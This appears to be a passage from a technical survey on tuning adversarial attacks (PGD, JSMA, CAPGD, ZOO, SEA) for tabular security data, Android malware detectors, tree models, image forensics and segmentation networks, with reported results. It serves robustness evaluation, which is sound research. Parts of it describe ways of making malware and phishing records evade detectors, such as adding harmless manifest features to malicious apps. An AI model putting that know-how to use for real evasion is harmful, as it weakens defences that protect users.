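None of this is specific to tabular data. Standardising the features rescales ε and α together, so their ratio stays the same. Mądry and colleagues also used steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, but they took 40 of them. The July study recommends α = ε/N, which fixes the main fault, but any backward step would then keep the attack from using the full ε. The rule α = 2.5ε/N, common in work on images, would be safer.

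In the earlier study, the UNSW-NB15 classifier had 73% accuracy on unaltered records after adversarial training, but an index of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. The index is an average of accuracies, so the attacks must have raised accuracy at some budgets. The cause may be label leaking, since Rajhans and Khawarey trained on single-step FGSM examples, or a mistake in the calculation. Either way, the higher index isn't good evidence of robustness.

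### Features that cannot change slightly

A larger step size helps little if no real website or connection could have the resulting features. A yes-or-no feature that equals 1 in a share p of records has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5. Switching it from 0 to 1 therefore changes it by at least two standard deviations, nearly seven times the largest budget in the July study. A feature with the values −1, 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1, so moving it to the next value changes it by at least one standard deviation.

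*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* describes its phishing features as having two or three values, although names such as NumDash suggest that some are counts. For a yes-or-no feature, an attack at ε = 0.3 can raise a 0 to at most 0.15. No website has such a value, and rounding it to the nearest valid value restores the original 0.

The index can therefore understate or overstate a model's robustness against a real attacker. The model may look weaker than it is because FGSM and PGD can combine many small changes that nobody could make in practice. It may also look stronger because the budget forbids switching one feature completely, which a real attacker can do.

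A cost-based budget suits such data better. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) studied phishing detectors that use 30 three-valued features. In their model, the attacker changes features in discrete steps, only in one direction, and each change has a cost. They report the minimal cost of evading the detector and the survival rate at each cost budget. These correspond to the smallest successful change and the robustness curve, with cost in place of a norm.

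### JSMA on malware

JSMA needs less adaptation than FGSM for yes-or-no features, because it already changes a few values by a large fixed amount. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used a version of it against Android malware detectors. They represented each app as a list of zeros and ones recording, for example, whether the app uses a certain system call or has internet access. Their data came from DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 apps, over 5,000 of them malicious.

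Starting from a malicious app, the attack repeats three steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the "benign" probability with respect to each feature.
2. Among the features that are 0 and that the attacker may add, choose the one with the largest derivative, and give up if no derivative is positive.
3. Set that feature to 1.

The attack stops when the network labels the app benign or when it has made 20 changes. JSMA's feature change θ no longer has to be chosen, because a missing feature can only go from 0 to 1. The search over pairs is also unnecessary, because the attack uses class probabilities instead of logits. The main number still set by hand is the limit of 20 changes, which is part of the threat model.

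The attack never removes a feature, since that could break the malware. It adds only manifest file entries that do not interfere with how the app works. Even so, it made networks misclassify up to 85% of malicious apps.

The same attack can give very different results on other data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) used it with a limit of 25 changes. All malicious apps in the APDS dataset evaded detection, with an average of 13.57 changes. In a version of DREBIN, only 33% did, with an average of 1.89. If the DREBIN average includes failed attempts, most of those attempts ended well before the limit, and raising the limit would not have helped. If it covers only successes, the failed attempts may have used all 25 changes.

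Overall accuracy alone would have hidden the successful evasions on the DREBIN data. It fell only from 99% to 98%, presumably because most of the apps are harmless.

Researchers also apply PGD to malware features. *Enhancing the PGD Attack* (2026) states that PGD's fixed step size limits its strength against Android malware detectors, and proposes a step size that changes during the attack. With binary features, any rule for changing the step size must also account for rounding. If the attacker rounds at the end, a feature must move by more than 0.5 to change, so an attack with a maximum displacement below 0.5 changes no features.

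### Features that depend on one another

Some features constrain others. The hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the address itself, for example, and an attack that moves each feature separately can easily break such a rule. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, require an adversarial example to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- Some features cannot change.
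- Each feature has a lower and an upper bound.
- Each feature has a type: continuous, whole-number or categorical.
- Certain numerical relations between features must hold.

An earlier attack, constrained PGD (CPGD), subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken constraint:

J(w, x, y) − Σ penalty(x, constraint)

A penalty is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation. For the hostname rule, it could be max(0, hostname length − address length). With this penalty, the attack searches for inputs that are both misclassified and valid.

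CPGD's step sizes follow a fixed schedule. With the ten iterations that Simonetto and colleagues used, they are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. If these are the Euclidean lengths of the steps, the attack can move a record by at most about 0.11ε in total, which is a more severe case of the fault in the security study.

Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD) keeps CPGD's penalised loss but uses Auto-PGD's adaptive step rule. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point. After each iteration, a repair step recalculates any feature whose value follows from the others. In an earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), the attack sets the gradient to zero for features that cannot change. Like Auto-PGD, CAPGD returns the best point it finds, whereas CPGD may discard its own.

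Simonetto and colleagues attacked only correctly classified records from the class that matters most, such as phishing sites or botnet traffic, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy for 5 of their 20 combinations of data and network. MOEVA is a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate records without using gradients. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then tries MOEVA on the remaining records.

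| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

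CPGD had almost no effect on the phishing network, so testing with it alone would make the network seem robust. Removing parts of CAPGD one at a time showed that the adaptive step mattered most on this network. Accuracy under attack was 34.6% without the adaptive step, 12.6% without the random start and 10.9% without the repair step. The repair step mattered more on the loan data, where most of the relations between features are non-linear. Removing it there raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4%.

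CAPGD failed completely on botnet traffic, which has 756 features and 360 constraints. Ten times as many gradient iterations did not help, but increasing the iterations of MOEVA, a genetic search, from 100 to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of two networks, VIME and RLN, to zero. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid adversarial example as correctly classified, so accuracy can stay high either because the attack did not fool the network or because it broke a constraint. Counting the two kinds of failure separately would show which part of the attack needs work.

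CAA was also less effective with a larger budget on the loan data, where TabTransformer's accuracy under attack rose from 2.2% at ε = 1 to 7.1% at ε = 5. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples at ε = 5 that it could find at ε = 1.

Researchers also use CAPGD and CAA against newer models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies both and includes the unaltered data as a third "attack" for comparison.

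### Tree models, which have no useful gradient

Many security systems use random forests or XGBoost, which combine large numbers of decision trees. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its output is constant between thresholds and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM, I-FGSM and JSMA therefore cannot use the gradient to choose how to change the input.

One substitute, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates each derivative by changing a feature slightly and measuring the change in loss. If the feature crosses no threshold, the estimate is still zero. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the researchers compared ZOO with Square Attack, the random search that AutoAttack includes, on 300 records per dataset:

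| Data and model | Accuracy without attack | Index, ZOO | Index, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, random forest | 97.7% | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 96.4% | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.299 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looked more robust than the random forest under ZOO and far less robust under Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's iterations from 20 to 200 left the index for XGBoost unchanged, and the researchers conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the model's piecewise-constant output. They varied the number of queries but not the distance over which ZOO tests each feature. A longer distance would cross more of the model's thresholds, so the distance would be worth varying before ruling out ZOO.

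### Rounding in image forensics

An 8-bit image file also stores pixel values as whole-number levels. An attack computes fractional values, and rounding them to fit the file undoes any change smaller than half a level.

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) attacked networks that detect whether someone has resized or filtered a photograph. They ran I-FGSM at evenly spaced strengths up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and kept the strength that fooled the network with the least distortion. They ran JSMA with two values of θ and let it change each pixel up to seven times. The table gives their results before rounding. The last column shows success on a second network of the same design trained on different photographs.

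| Attack | Average largest change, in levels | Success on the attacked network | Success on the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, strengths 0.001 apart | 0.25 to 0.27 | 100% | 0% to 7% |
| I-FGSM, strengths 0.01 apart | 2.55 | 100% | 0.2% to 94% |
| JSMA, θ = 0.01 | 14 to 17 | 98% to 99% | 0% to 11% |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 32 to 69 | 99% to 100% | 0% to 78% |

With the finer spacing, the largest change to a typical image was about a quarter of a level, so rounding should restore most of these images exactly. Barni and colleagues found that rounding weakened the attacks on the original network, but gave no figures. JSMA's changes are large enough to survive rounding.

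The average changes under I-FGSM are almost exactly one increment of the list of strengths (0.001 × 255 = 0.255 and 0.01 × 255 = 2.55), which means the smallest strength on the list nearly always worked. The spacing of the list therefore determined the size of the change. The tenfold wider spacing also made the attack transfer much better in three of the four cases.

Rounding can also push an image over its budget. If ε is 2.55 levels, for example, a change of 2.55 levels rounds to 3. If the attack rounds after every step, steps shorter than half a level have no effect, however many it takes. Setting both ε and α to whole numbers of levels avoids both problems.

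Other researchers have changed the rounding or the attack itself. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) describes a gradient attack by Tondi that produces whole-number pixel values directly. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as a search among the 2ⁿ images that can be made by rounding each of n pixels up or down. Rounding every pixel to the nearest level gives only one of these images. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide which way to round, so the stored image keeps more of the attack's effect.

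### One loss for thousands of predictions

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel. An attacker wants to make as many of these predictions wrong as possible with a single altered image. PGD is weak at this when it maximizes the obvious loss, the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all the pixels, even with a suitable step size.

The problem with cross-entropy is that it keeps increasing as wrong pixels become more wrong. The derivative of a pixel's loss with respect to its true class's logit is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Suppose there are two classes, and pixel A is already wrong, with p = 0.05, while pixel B is still right, with p = 0.8. Their weights in the gradient are 0.95 and 0.2. If raising some input value lowers A's true-class logit and raises B's at the same rate, the attack raises that value. This makes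 A more wrong and B harder to change, although only B could add to the number of errors.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, point out that an attack may have to change 100,000 predictions or more at once. They tested several replacement losses:

- **Masked cross-entropy** leaves out pixels that are already wrong. In the example, only B would count.
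- **Balanced masked cross-entropy** also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, so that small classes count as much as large ones.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** has a gradient that fades to zero as p approaches zero, so very wrong pixels lose their influence without a mask.

The fading gradient would be a drawback in ordinary image classification, where an attack may need to change a single confident wrong prediction. An earlier attack, *SegPGD* (2022), splits the loss into one part for correctly classified pixels and another for misclassified ones.

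The balanced loss suits the measure that most segmentation papers report, mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and true regions by the number in either, then averages the results over classes. The usual calculation pools all the test images, so an attack on one image can't optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues instead lower the average accuracy per class, which is never less than the mIoU.

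Their ensemble, SEA, combines the three losses. The table compares it with SegPGD and CosPGD, another attack with a modified loss, on networks trained on the Pascal VOC photographs. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, after 300 iterations.

| Network | ε | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.25/255 | 76.6%, 48.0% | 74.0%, 43.7% | 70.0%, 36.9% |
| Undefended | 1/255 | 17.2%, 8.1% | 12.9%, 4.2% | 4.9%, 0.6% |
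| Adversarially trained | 4/255 | 89.0%, 65.6% | 88.7%, 64.8% | 88.6%, 64.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 77.8%, 47.3% | 74.2%, 41.4% | 71.7%, 34.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 12/255 | 56.6%, 26.4% | 45.3%, 15.8% | 28.1%, 5.5% |

On the defended network, the attacks perform almost equally at 4/255 but very differently at 12/255. This fits the explanation, because already-wrong pixels can divert the attack from the remaining pixels only once there are many of them. Combining attacks is not the main source of the gain either, since masked cross-entropy alone reduced accuracy to 31.5% at 12/255, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD.

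The undefended network's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 4.9% at a budget of one grey level, so the usual budget of 8/255 would be useless for comparing attacks on it. But saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would undo every change made within a budget of 0.25/255, a weakness the forensic attacks share.

Attacks on segmentation models can also have other goals. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes attacks that delete certain objects from the predicted scene while keeping it meaningful. A high total number of wrong pixels would be a poor measure of success for those attacks.

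### What to keep and what to set again

Settings expressed as proportions of the budget carry over to new tasks better than absolute values. Simonetto and colleagues kept Auto-PGD's first step of 2ε and its checkpoint constants for four very different tabular datasets, although they ran only ten iterations. Running 100 iterations instead lowered robust accuracy under CAA by at most 3.5 points across the 20 cases. By contrast, a fixed step of 0.01 made PGD weaker than FGSM on security data.

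| Part of the attack | What can carry over | What to set for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | the practice of testing several values | the norm or cost, and its units |
| Steps | α as a proportion of ε, with Nα ≥ ε | the smallest change that survives rounding |
| Allowed changes | clipping to the budget | fixed features, valid values and relations between features |
| Direction of search | the input gradient, if the model has a useful one | a search without gradients for tree models |
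| Loss | cross-entropy or a margin loss, for a single prediction | weights for the separate predictions, if there are many |
| Score | robust accuracy | the class or the kind of error that matters |

A final check should use the finished object, whether that is the saved image, the valid record or the working app. Rounding and repair can each undo an attack or push it past its perturbation budget, so the evaluator should do both before measuring the change and running the model again.
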